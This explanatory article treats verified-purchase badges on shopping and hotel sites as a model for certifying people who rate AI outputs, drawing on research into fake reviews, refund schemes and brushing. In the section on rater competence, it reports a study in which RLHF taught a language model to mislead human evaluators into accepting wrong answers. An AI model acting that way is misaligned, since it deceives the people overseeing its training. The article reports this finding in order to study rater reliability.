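# Verified-purchase badges as a model for certifying the people who rate AI outputs

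## What a purchase badge certifies and how people rate AI outputs

A verified-purchase badge is a label that an online shop or review platform puts on a review when its own records tie that review to a sale. Anyone can write a review, so the badge helps readers tell a customer from a friend of the seller. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem. They ask people to compare the answers that AI models produce, then use the choices to train and rank the models, but outsiders seldom learn who made the choices or how carefully.

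A platform attaches the badge to a review if its order records show that the reviewer's account bought the product. Amazon's *Behind the scenes*, the company's description of its review system, adds a condition about the price paid. People who bought the item elsewhere can still review it on Amazon, but without the badge. A purchase gate is stricter because it allows only recorded buyers to post reviews.

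The word "verified" can also refer to more than one kind of check. *Reviewer Badges*, a help page from Yotpo, which sells review software to online shops, lists "Verified Buyer" and "Verified Reviewer" as separate labels. Only people who review something they bought from the shop get the "Verified Buyer" label.

Amazon generates short AI summaries of what customers think of a product, using only reviews from verified purchases. The badge filters human opinion before software processes it, and a certificate for AI raters would do a similar job.

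### From a click to a score

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to a prompt. A program can mark some replies by checking whether the answer to a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training models by reward, relies almost entirely on such checks because they cost almost nothing to run and give the same score every time. These checks can't settle whether a reply was helpful, so developers use human judgement for such questions, or another AI model in its place.

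The usual way to collect the judgement is to show a person two replies and ask which is better. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on these methods, gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Reply A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Reply B mentions only light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater picks A, and the developer stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected replies. A collection of these records is called preference data.

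Lambert points out in the course textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, which is why comparison suits people. But the choice is only relative, so when both replies are wrong, the rater still picks the less wrong one.

To turn choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It starts by giving each item a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths, p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, gives the form in general use:

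P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose reply A has a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, and raters should pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the gap matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the curve as a local approximation to a messier process, so nobody needs to believe that human taste really follows it.

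A reward model learns to produce these scores. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and reply. In training, the penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. When A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

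*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps. People rank outputs, and the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. The developer then trains a reward model on the combined rankings and uses it to train the language model further towards replies that score well. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on people's choices directly, but they still need people to make those choices.

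A public ranking can use the same formula with one score for each AI model in place of one for each reply.

The formula has no term for the person who chose. If the gap is again 1 but one choice in ten is a coin flip, A's share drops from 73% to about 71%, and the best-fitting gap shrinks to 0.89. If that tenth of the choices always goes to B because somebody wants B to win, A's share drops to 66% and the gap to 0.65. A developer who has only the totals will see a smaller gap in both cases, and can't tell whether it comes from bored or bribed raters or from an honest difference of opinion.

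### Paid workers, public voters and users

Most of the human preference data behind the best-known models comes from paid workers. Lambert describes a process in which a developer signs a contract with a data company, the two agree on long written instructions, and the data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A small contract costs about $500,000, and the buyer expects to throw away a good part of the early batches. The policy-tracking site ConductAtlas reproduces a passage from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the document a developer publishes about a model's training and tests) that lists "preference selection" among the jobs workers do for the company through outside platforms.

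Public voters are the second source. Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed AI models and vote. Arena's *FAQ* says the site shows the models' names only after the vote, leaves votes cast with the names showing out of the ranking, and lets visitors vote as often as they like. Voters don't have to show any expertise, and they get free use of the models. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), Arena's chief executive sees the site as competing "for the same dollar" as the companies that supply paid raters.

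The third group is ordinary users of a finished product. A chatbot may offer two replies and ask which one the user prefers, or put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each reply. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once and record which one the user selects. The company decides whether to use these choices for training or only to compare versions of the product, and the user can't tell which from the screen.

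One developer may draw on several of these groups. According to the Claude 4 system card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the training data includes material from labelling services, paid contractors and users who opted in. The public does not know how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much comes from other AI models.

### Seven claims about a rater

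Anyone who wants to certify raters must first decide what to certify. They could certify at least seven different claims, and a purchase record is much stronger evidence for some than for others. For example, a five-star review of an electric kettle might carry a verified-purchase badge and praise how fast the kettle boils.

| Claim | What it asserts about the rater | What the kettle order shows |
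|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account belongs to a particular real person | A payment and a delivery address worked, which is a hint |
| Uniqueness | The person holds only one account | A second badge from a second account would cost a second kettle, which deters only the thrifty |
| Continuity | The person who passed the check is the one doing the rating now | The same account bought and reviewed, but two people can share an account |
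| Exposure | The rater had the rated thing in front of them | The customer ordered this very kettle |
| Attention | The rater examined it and made the judgement personally | Nothing: the kettle may still be in its box |
| Competence | The rater is able to judge it | Nothing directly: most people can tell whether water boils quickly, few whether the wiring is safe |
| Disinterest | Nobody rewards the rater for a particular verdict | Nothing about money that the seller may have sent the buyer privately |

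Exposure is the only claim that the order directly supports. The buyer may have given the kettle away as a present, but the order is still much better evidence of exposure than a reader has for an unlabelled review. For the other claims, Amazon relies on separate rules against reviews by people with a financial interest in the product, and on software that analyses links between accounts, sign-in activity and signs of a gift card or other reimbursement.

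The position is almost reversed for AI ratings. The website that collects the rating has usually just produced both replies and shown them to the rater, so it already has a log of exposure, whereas a shop has to search its order records. The difficulty is in establishing the other six.

Attention is the clearest case. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on how to pay and monitor raters, assumes that unmonitored raters will drift into answering at random to save effort. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested how random votes would affect a ranking. They took 55,000 published votes from Arena, treated them as correct, and replaced a share of them with random ones. Replacing 10% moved two of the three AI models they followed by five places. They could not say how many real voters choose at random, because nobody had measured it.

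They also showed that careless votes are hard to find afterwards, because even careful raters can disagree so much that disagreement is poor evidence of carelessness. Four motivated computer science students with unlimited time rated answers to open-ended questions on five qualities. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, the highest of the twenty agreement scores, one per quality for each pair of models, was 27, and five were below zero.

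The second half of the attention claim, that the rater made the judgement *personally*, has become harder to define. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, openly let its human annotators consult search engines and leading AI models while they judged. This may well have made the labels more accurate, but a buyer who wanted a human opinion would need to know about this help.

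Rater competence matters more for AI answers than for household products, because a language model can learn to sound right even when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) concludes that training on an imperfect reward taught a model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators of wrong answers. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy increased, but human approval rose slightly or fell. An attentive and honest rater can therefore still make a model worse.

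A claim of disinterest fails when someone with a stake in the result votes for a favourite, and such vote rigging is a known threat to public rankings. Payment alone does not make the claim false, because a worker who earns the same whichever reply she picks has no reason to favour either, although she may have a reason to hurry. Identity, uniqueness and continuity have little to do with whether any single judgement is good. They matter when a platform counts raters, bans someone, or relies on a test that the account holder passed last month.

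How much weight each claim deserves depends on what the developer wants from the rater. Coyne's paper distinguishes three roles. In the first, raters extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time for, so the right rater is whoever best reproduces that judgement. In the second, raters supply evidence, and they need knowledge or expertise if the question is factual. In the third, raters have some authority to decide how a system should behave, so they need to be a random or representative sample of the public. The seven claims don't include representativeness because it is a property of a group, and a certificate attached to one person can't establish it.

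Even if a platform could certify raters perfectly, some of their ratings might not reflect preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding a settled opinion, or make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so the choice of which raters to keep can change the result considerably.

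The comparison with retail depends on which of the seven claims matter for AI ratings and whether a record that the platform holds can prove them. These questions are still open, but Prolific, a company that recruits people for research and AI work, already offers preference data from "verified participants" on its sales page *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Several proposals come near the idea of a badge for raters. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* recommends authenticating voters. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) outlines a platform that gives contributors of test questions a bonus for proof of expertise, such as a university email address or a Google Scholar profile, and scores reviewers by how closely they track the consensus. That measure is awkward for open-ended questions, given how little the four students agreed. Ontology's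 *Reward models need reward-model QA* goes furthest, calling for a signed, traceable credential behind every judgement, though Ontology sells identity technology and would gain from the demand. None of them uses the purchase badge as a model. This reference makes that comparison because retailers have been checking reviews against sales for years, long enough for people to find ways around the check.

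## Expedia against TripAdvisor as a test of buyer-only reviewing

In 2011 the travel websites Expedia and TripAdvisor carried reviews of many of the same hotels but had different rules about who could write them. Expedia, which sells hotel rooms, accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. TripAdvisor accepted reviews from anyone who ticked a box declaring that they had no connection with the hotel and had accepted no payment for the review. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared the two sites to test whether hoteliers posted false reviews where the rules made it easy.

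The researchers looked for a surplus of good or bad reviews at the hotels where somebody had the most to gain from faking them. They didn't try to pick out individual fakes, because people who write false reviews copy the style of real ones. An extreme review also proves little, since guests who had a wonderful or dreadful stay may be especially keen to write.

### The same hotels on two sites

The sample came from the American cities ranked 25th to 75th by population, excluding Las Vegas, where reviewers often write about the casino instead of the hotel. It contained 2,931 hotels reviewed on both sites, with 350,485 reviews on TripAdvisor and 123,569 on Expedia. The average hotel was rated lower on TripAdvisor, with 3.52 stars compared with 3.95 on Expedia. About 25% of its TripAdvisor reviews gave one or two stars, compared with about 15% on Expedia.

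That gap of ten percentage points isn't evidence of fraud, because TripAdvisor's users may simply be fussier. Hotel quality can't explain it, since both sites review the same hotels. The researchers therefore compared the gap across different kinds of hotel, a method economists call difference in differences. If fussiness explains the whole gap, it should be about as wide for a hotel with a competitor next door as for one that stands alone. A wider gap next to a competitor would be a reason to suspect the competitor of fraud.

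A false bad review of a hotel benefits a competitor only if the competitor is close enough to take the guest, so the researchers recorded whether each hotel had another within half a kilometre, and about three-quarters did.

They also recorded who owned each hotel and its neighbours. A false review helps only one hotel, but an owner who gets caught may suffer at every hotel they own. When it came out that an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland had solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor posted a warning about that hotel and removed reviews from others in the same group, although they didn't share a brand. An owner with one hotel therefore has more reason to cheat than a company with forty.

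Guests can see a hotel's brand but usually not its owner. One Hampton Inn may belong to the person who runs it and another to a company with dozens of hotels. This supports the argument, because it is hard to see why TripAdvisor's users would dislike a hotel more than Expedia's users do just because the hotel next door has a small owner.

The paper's appendix puts the incentive into a model of two competing firms. A firm chooses an amount of false praise, e, and pays a cost of δe²/2, where δ stands for the damage it would suffer if caught. The most profitable amount is

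e = p/(2δt)

where p is the firm's price and t measures how reluctant customers are to switch to the other firm. Doubling the damage halves the faking. Attacks on the competitor follow the same formula with their own δ. In the model, readers know how much faking to expect and discount it perfectly, so nobody gains from it. But the firms can't stop, because readers would go on discounting the reviews of a firm that had become honest.

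Each effect in the main results is a change in the gap between the two sites (TripAdvisor's share minus Expedia's), after allowing for differences between hotels, such as age, class and city.

| Feature of the hotel | Reviews counted | Change in the gap, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has any neighbour | One and two stars | +3.0 | 1.2 |
| Has an independent neighbour | One and two stars | +1.7 | 0.9 |
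| Has a neighbour whose owner has several hotels | One and two stars | −2.5 | 0.9 |
| Is independent | Five stars | +2.4 | 1.0 |
| Has an owner with several hotels | Five stars | −3.1 | 0.8 |

A hotel beside an independent competitor with a small owner thus has a gap 4.7 percentage points wider than an isolated hotel, or about six extra bad reviews among the average hotel's 120 on TripAdvisor. If the neighbour is a chain hotel whose owner has several hotels, the gap is only 0.5 points wider (3.0 minus 2.5). An independent hotel with a small owner also has about seven more five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner.

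The missing effects are just as informative. A hotel's own ownership had no clear effect on its bad reviews, and its neighbours had none on its five-star reviews. We would expect this pattern if hoteliers praise themselves and attack their neighbours, but there is no reason to expect it from differences in taste between the two sites' users.

The evidence for attacks on competitors is stronger than the evidence for self-praise, because TripAdvisor's users might really prefer independent hotels. Controlling for age, class and other traits cut the self-praise estimates roughly in half, so unmeasured traits might account for more of them. Also allowing the two sites' users to have different tastes for each of the ten largest brands reduced the effect of being independent from 2.4 points to 0.8, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The neighbour estimates hardly changed in that test.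 The steadiest, the effect of a neighbour with a large owner, stayed between −2.5 and −2.6 whether "nearby" meant 300 metres or 900.

Replacing Expedia with Orbitz, another booking site, gave similar results, though some were smaller. A more recent hotel study, *The Platform Matters*, compared guests' posted ratings with their answers to a survey and found that the biases differ from site to site. On TripAdvisor, guests who were negative in the survey posted more positive ratings. This supports the decision not to draw conclusions from the raw gap. It would undermine the main result only if this tendency varied with the ownership of neighboring hotels.

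### What the gate achieves

Mayzlin and colleagues conclude that verifying purchases limits promotional reviews. A false review on Expedia costs the price of a room, and the site can identify who booked from the card payment. The price deters hoteliers more from attacking a competitor than from praising their own hotel, because they have to pay the competitor for a night but get most of the money back when they book a room in their own hotel. In online shopping, a refund from the seller has the same effect.

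Accepting reviews only from buyers also reduces the number of reviews. The average hotel had 42 on Expedia against 120 on TripAdvisor, though some of that difference must be due to TripAdvisor being mainly a review site. If ratings vary equally on both sites, an average of 42 reviews has about 1.7 times the random error of an average of 120.

The study doesn't show how many of TripAdvisor's reviews were fake. It detects only faking that varies with a hotel's ownership and neighbours, so if every hotel faked ten reviews, the comparison would miss all of them. It also doesn't show that Expedia's reviews were accurate. Expedia is the benchmark because posting fake reviews there is expensive, but nobody checked its ratings against the hotels themselves.

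Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, did try to estimate the total. They trained a text classifier on 400 false reviews of Chicago hotels, bought for a dollar each, and 400 five-star reviews from the web that they assumed to be honest. It was right nearly 90% of the time on an even mix of the two, but false reviews are much rarer than that in practice, so most of its alarms would be mistakes. The basic correction is

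share false = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The classifier detected about 90% of the false reviews in its test and wrongly flagged about 11% of the honest ones. At those rates, it would flag about 16% of reviews on a site where 6% are false, and about 13% on a site where 2% are false. Two-thirds of the reviews flagged on the first site would be honest. Estimates of how many reviews are false therefore depend on small differences in the share flagged, and calculating them directly from that share and the error rates often gave negative answers on the real data. A version that allowed for uncertainty in the error rates put false reviews at about 6% on TripAdvisor and 2% on Hotels.com, which required reviewers to have booked.

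These figures cover only positive reviews of Chicago hotels, and Ott and colleagues trust the ranking of the sites more than the percentages. Mayzlin and colleagues add that the paid writers had never visited the hotels, whereas a manager faking a review knows what the rooms look like. Even so, two methods with quite different weaknesses both indicate more faking where anyone could post.

When Ott and colleagues left out everyone's first review on TripAdvisor, their estimate of the share of fake reviews fell to about 5%. Leaving out second reviews as well lowered it to about 4%. They doubted that the reduction would last once fakers learned of the rule, since writing an extra review takes little effort. A requirement that AI raters build up a history before their votes count would have the same weakness.

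A badge may also help on a site that still lets anyone post reviews. Kokkodis, Lappas and Kane (2022), in *Optional purchase verification in e‐commerce platforms*, analysed 336,043 book reviews to study the effect of introducing optional verification on a platform. False reviews became less common, although posting one was still free. Average ratings fell, because most of the false reviews had been positive.

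Differing incentives plausibly explain the contrast between hotels and books here. A traveller needs only one room for the night, so a hotelier gains by attacking competitors. Someone interested in a subject may buy two books on it, so an author may gain little from attacking a competing title, as Mayzlin and colleagues point out. Which false reviews a buyer-only rule keeps out depends on who stands to profit from them. A developer can climb an AI ranking either by winning votes or by making others lose them, so it would be unwise to watch only for false praise.

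### Reviewers who had bought 150 other things

Hoteliers who fake reviews do it for money, but some people with no financial motive also review things they never bought. In *Reviews Without a Purchase* (2014), Anderson and Simester studied the website of a large clothing retailer that sold its own brand. For about 5% of the reviews, they found no record that the reviewer had bought the item.

The missing records were unlikely to have an innocent explanation, such as a purchase at another shop. According to Kellogg Insight's *Good Customers, Bad Reviews* (2013), an article from Anderson's university about the research, the retailer was the only seller of its products, only registered users could post reviews, and card numbers linked purchases across its sales channels. The researchers also ruled out gifts as an explanation.

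The unmatched reviews were more negative, and twice as likely to give the lowest rating. They were about 40% longer but less likely to mention how the garment fitted or felt. They also contained more of the signs that earlier research had linked to lying, such as strings of exclamation marks. These signs are weak evidence of lying in any single review, but the missing purchases also suggest it.

More than 12,000 customers wrote these reviews. They had made over 150 purchases each on average, so they were very unlikely to work for a competitor, and they weren't boycotting the shop, since they kept buying from it. Anderson and Simester think these customers were acting as "self-appointed brand managers". The reviews often contained phrases like "carry more" or "go back to", which make more sense as advice to the company than to other shoppers. This explanation is still a guess about motives,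 and it explains the tone better than it explains why anyone would review a product they hadn't bought.

The site had over 300,000 reviews, so 5% is about 15,000, or little more than one for each of these customers. A limit on accounts or reviews per person would have caught almost none of them. They were real people with long histories at the shop and no financial interest in the verdict. Their claim to exposure clearly failed, and a purchase record can check that claim.

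Limiting reviews to buyers would have changed the overall ratings only slightly. If 5% of reviews are twice as likely as the rest to give the lowest rating, they raise the total number of lowest ratings by about 5%. Anderson nevertheless estimates that such reviews cost the company 1–2% of its revenue.

AI rating sites can rule out this kind of reviewer from their own logs, though not a rater who votes without reading the replies.

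### Honest buyers and a biased average

Even if every review is honest and comes from a buyer, the average can be misleading, because people who expect to dislike something tend not to buy it.

Suppose 100 travellers are looking at a hotel with a loud rooftop bar. Half would enjoy staying there and give it five stars, and half would hate it and give it two. The hotel's page mentions the bar, so most people can guess which half they belong to. Forty of those who would enjoy it book a room, along with ten who would hate it.

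| Who rates the hotel | Five stars | Two stars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 travellers | 50 | 50 | 3.5 |
| The 50 who choose to book | 40 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 50 travellers sent there at random (typical result) | 25 | 25 | 3.5 |

The buyers-only average is almost a full star higher than the rating travellers in general would give, even though nobody has lied. If the hotel next door posted ten false one-star reviews on an open site, the average there would drop to about 3.8, which happens to be closer to the 3.5 that travellers in general would give. Removing the fakes would still be right, but it would move the average further from that rating.

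For a traveller who has read about the bar and still wants to book, 4.4 is the more useful figure. But such averages can mislead people who use them to compare hotels. An identical hotel that didn't mention its bar would attract both groups equally and score 3.5, so the hotel that disclosed its bar would look much better.

The bias can also go the other way. *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* (Li and Hitt, 2008) studies early buyers, whose tastes may differ from those of later ones. Early buyers of a gadget, for example, may care most about its features, while later buyers want it to be easy to use. Readers could correct for this if they knew what the reviewers wanted, but that is hard to tell from a star rating. Li and Hitt conclude that self-selection can distort sales "even if all reviews are truthful".

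Differences between verified and unverified reviews are hard to interpret because different kinds of people may write them. Spiegel Research Center's *Self motivated vs prompted reviews* gives an average of 4.34 stars for verified buyers and 3.89 for anonymous reviewers. The anonymous group included people who had bought the product in a shop or received it as a present. The verified buyers had also received a prompt to write a review, while the others wrote without one, perhaps because they were annoyed. Fraud might explain part of the difference, but these averages can't show how much.

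Some readers seem aware of the problem. In *What Happens When Platforms Disclose the Purchase History Associated with Product Reviews?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues examined the effect of Amazon labelling verified purchases. Verified reviews received fewer "helpful" votes than unverified ones, which the researchers attribute partly to readers suspecting that buyers were favourably disposed from the start. But unverified reviews also became longer after the change, and length alone might have brought them some votes.

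### Assigned and chosen items

The way to avoid this bias is to assign people the items they rate. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 study that did this with listeners to Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio. Listeners could normally rate songs as they played, and their ratings influenced what the station played next. The researchers asked each participant to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, provided a thirty-second clip of each, and compared these ratings with those the same people had given in normal use. The main analysis covered 5,400 listeners.

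Four- and five-star ratings were many times less common for the random songs. The difference came from which songs the listeners rated, not from stricter standards. In about 1,700 cases a person had rated the same song both in the study and in normal use, and the two ratings generally agreed.

Some of the selection happened after people had heard a song. When asked how often they rate songs they love, 94% of participants answered "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. Requiring a purchase doesn't prevent this selection, because buyers with lukewarm opinions can still choose not to leave a review.

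When people compare two AI replies, the website or the developer has usually chosen the replies. Arena hides the models' names until visitors vote, so they can't avoid a model they expect to dislike. In this respect the ratings are better than hotel reviews, because guests choose their hotels. But Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so the results reflect the questions they like to ask. People who press the thumbs-up button in a chatbot have chosen the product, the question and whether to give a rating at all, so they are more like Expedia's guests.

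Paid raters fall somewhere in between if they can skip or choose tasks, as many online workers are used to doing. *Beyond the Stars* (2025), an experiment on how ratings guide choices, recruited its participants from such workers and used paid tasks as the products, so that the researchers could control who "bought" and who rated. A worker who avoids medical questions because they are difficult may improve the quality of the ratings, but one who avoids long replies because they take time leaves them to the least careful raters. A log of the tasks each rater saw and skipped would help a developer tell these cases apart.

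## Amazon's Verified Purchase badge and the refunded purchase

To post a false review on Expedia, someone had to pay for a hotel room, which helped keep such reviews off the site. Amazon's badge relies on a similar deterrent, because reviewers must pay for the product to earn one, but many sellers get around this by refunding the customer.

According to Amazon, a review gets the "Verified Purchase" label if the reviewer bought the item on Amazon and paid a price available to most Amazon shoppers. A reviewer who has no order for the product therefore doesn't get the badge.

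The price condition stops sellers from using giveaways disguised as sales to get badged reviews. Suppose a seller sends fifty friends a private code for 95% off a $25 lamp. Each friend could place a real order for $1.25, but their reviews wouldn't get the badge because most shoppers couldn't have bought the lamp at that price.

Amazon's rules, as quoted by the book-marketing blog Build Book Buzz, require a customer to have spent at least $50 by card in the past 12 months to post any review, even one without the badge. Meeting that minimum lets an account review many products, but each badge requires a separate purchase.

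### How the refund works

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022) gives the fullest account of how sellers repay buyers. For the study, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers.

A seller posts a photograph of the product with a phrase such as "need reviews" or "refund after pp" (PayPal), and arranges the rest with recruits by private message. To avoid Amazon's detection software, the seller doesn't send a link. The recruit types keywords into Amazon's search box, finds the product from its photograph and pays the full price. Sellers usually ask recruits to wait ten days before posting a long five-star review, preferably with pictures. Once the review is up, the seller refunds the price through PayPal, and most sellers also offer to cover the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products, the seller added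 a cash payment averaging $6.24.

The refunded purchase meets both of Amazon's conditions. A real customer placed an order at the ordinary price, so the badge is correct, but it doesn't show whether anyone repaid the buyer. The buyer is not a disinterested reviewer, because the seller pays only for five stars. Many recruits also pay little attention to the product, and never use it or even open the box.

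Between late March and October 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 active Facebook groups on a typical day. The groups averaged 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews per day each, or about 13,000 requests a day in total, although some sellers and reviewers belonged to several groups. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but they quickly reappeared.

Websites offered the same service. In *How a thriving fake review industry is gaming Amazon marketplace*, Walsh reports that the British consumer organisation Which? joined ten of them in December 2020. Five of the businesses had 702,000 reviewers between them. Some forbade reviewers to return the goods because Amazon monitors returns.

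### What sellers gained

The research assistants sampled about 1,500 products from the Facebook groups between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers then tracked these products' reviews, prices and sales on Amazon, and the reviews of 2,714 competing products from the same search results.

When the researchers first saw a product in the groups, it had on average 4.4 stars and 183 reviews. Only 94 of the 1,500 products were in their first month on Amazon. So the sellers weren't mainly trying to launch new products or rescue poorly rated ones.

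After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The average rating of each week's reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20, though some of the extra sales were the recruits' own orders.

These figures alone can't show that false reviews attract genuine customers, because many sellers also cut their prices and bought advertising at about the same time. But in mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting around then, and their products gained few or no extra reviews. He et al. matched these products with similar ones whose sellers had recruited at other times, and used the 74 as a control group.

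The researchers measured the effect on Amazon's sales rank, in which 1 is the bestseller. Relative to the control group, the other products' rank number fell by about 31%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 45%. (A 2021 draft of the paper gives 45.5%, but its coefficient of −0.375 on the logarithm of the rank implies a fall of 31%.) The difference disappeared when the researchers ran the analysis as if the mass deletion had happened four weeks earlier or later, which supports their interpretation. Because the control group is small, the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

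Sales and ratings fell after recruiting stopped, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. Some customers who left one-star ratings may have been trying to lower a rating they thought was inflated, but the product had still disappointed them. That is hard to reconcile with the theory that good sellers buy false reviews to get noticed.

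Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the Facebook sample, compared with 23% on the competing products. The badge was almost useless for predicting which reviews Amazon would delete, since 98% of the deleted reviews and 96% of the remaining ones had it. The median deletion came 53 days after posting, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days, so most of these sellers had finished recruiting by the time Amazon acted.

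### What a false review costs

The full price of the product is a poor guide to what a refunded purchase costs the seller. The seller sends the buyer $25, but Amazon has already passed on most of the $25 that the buyer paid. He and colleagues give the remaining cost as

cost = M + P(t + f + c) + R

where M is the cost of producing the item, P its price, t the sales tax rate, f PayPal's fee, c Amazon's commission and R any cash for the reviewer. Their example is a $25 product that costs $15 to produce. The table uses the rates in the paper, which may have changed since: 6.56% for tax, 2.9% for PayPal and 8% for Amazon, which charged 15% in some categories. It adds the average cash payment of $6.24, and assumes that a reviewer would accept the same sum where no purchase was necessary.

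| Cost to the seller | With a purchase | Without a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | $15.00 | $0 |
| Amazon's commission | $2.00 | $0 |
| Sales tax repaid to the buyer | $1.64 | $0 |
| PayPal's fee | $0.73 | $0 |
| Reviewer's fee | $6.24 | $6.24 |
| Total | $25.61 | $6.24 |

On these assumptions, requiring a purchase makes a false review about four times as expensive. Most sellers in the Facebook groups gave reviewers only the free product as a reward, which lowers the cost to $19.37. A false review without a purchase could also cost much less, since Ott and colleagues paid only a dollar each for their false hotel reviews.

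Whether the extra cost deters a seller depends on the profit from each genuine sale. In the example, the seller makes $8 on a $25 sale after paying $15 for the goods and $2 to Amazon. The seller needs about 3.2 extra sales to recover $25.61, but only about 0.8 to recover $6.24.

The number of sales a seller needs to recover the cost of a refunded review depends heavily on what the product costs to make. If a $25 product costs $20 to make, a refunded review costs the seller $30.61 and each genuine sale earns only $3, so it takes about ten sales to break even. If the product costs $5 to make, the review costs $15.61 and each sale earns $18, so one sale is enough. The purchase requirement is therefore weakest against cheaply made goods with a large mark-up, which are the ones shoppers most need protection from.

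The formula leaves out the risk of punishment, which would raise the cost. It also leaves out a benefit, because each refunded purchase counts as a sale and may move the product up Amazon's search results. One company in the Which? investigation sold this benefit directly, offering to have its pool of buyers search for chosen terms and buy the product to win the separate "Amazon's Choice" label in under two weeks.

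Attacking a competitor costs more, as it did for the hoteliers. The attacker must repay the recruit for the competitor's $25 product and gets none of that money back from Amazon. With the same reviewer's fee, the total is $33.61. If the competitor's goods also cost $15, the extra $8 is the competitor's profit on the sale. In the Facebook groups, He and colleagues saw sellers buying only positive reviews, as we would expect from this difference in cost.

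Amazon also collects a $2 commission on every refunded purchase, so the trade raises its short-term revenue. This doesn't show that Amazon tolerates the trade, and the company has an interest in reviews that customers trust.

### Brushing

A seller can also create a purchase record without recruiting a customer. In a practice called brushing, the seller opens or takes over a customer account, orders its own product, and sends a parcel to a real person who ordered nothing. The parcel may contain the product or something lighter and cheaper, because the seller mainly needs the carrier to record a delivery. The seller then writes a review from that account.

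Brushing can be cheaper than a refund. In the example above, the seller would still lose $2.00 in commission and $1.64 in tax, but wouldn't pay a reviewer or a PayPal fee. If a trinket and its postage cost $4, the review costs $7.64.

A recruit who gets a refund is a real person who received the product and might have tried it. With brushing, the person named on the parcel isn't the reviewer, so both the reviewer's identity and their exposure to the product are false. Stricter checks on account ownership would make brushing harder but would do nothing about refunds, because the recruit is who they claim to be. Similarly, if an AI rating company checked its workers' passports, those checks wouldn't reveal whether somebody was privately paying the workers to favour one model.

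### Finding sellers through their reviewers

Because each order looks genuine, researchers have looked for evidence in patterns across many orders. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022), the original team and two new members used the products from the Facebook groups to test different detection methods.

Their main method relies on review buyers recruiting from a small pool of people. Suppose two sellers each buy 50 reviews from the same pool of 1,000 reviewers. If the reviewers choose products at random, the two products will have 2.5 reviewers in common on average. If ordinary products each had 50 reviewers drawn at random from ten million customers, about one pair of products in 4,000 would share a reviewer. Real customers don't choose at random, but the difference is large enough to remain even if their tastes overlap considerably.

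The researchers built a network in which each product is a point, and a line joins two products that share a reviewer. They calculated several measures for each product. The most useful was the clustering coefficient, which measures how many pairs of the products joined to a given product are also joined to each other. The second most useful was eigenvector centrality, which is high for a product that shares reviewers with other well-connected products.

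They trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

| Information used | Correct overall | Review buyers detected | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 82% | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 81% | 75% | 14% |
| Text of the reviews | 77% | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 60% | 34% | 21% |
| Everything combined | 86% | 83% | 12% |

Using shared reviewers was only a percentage point better overall than using ratings and timing. A better reason to use the network is that sellers would find it hard to evade. A seller can easily tell recruits to vary their wording or post on different days, but avoiding shared reviewers means finding people who don't already review for other sellers.

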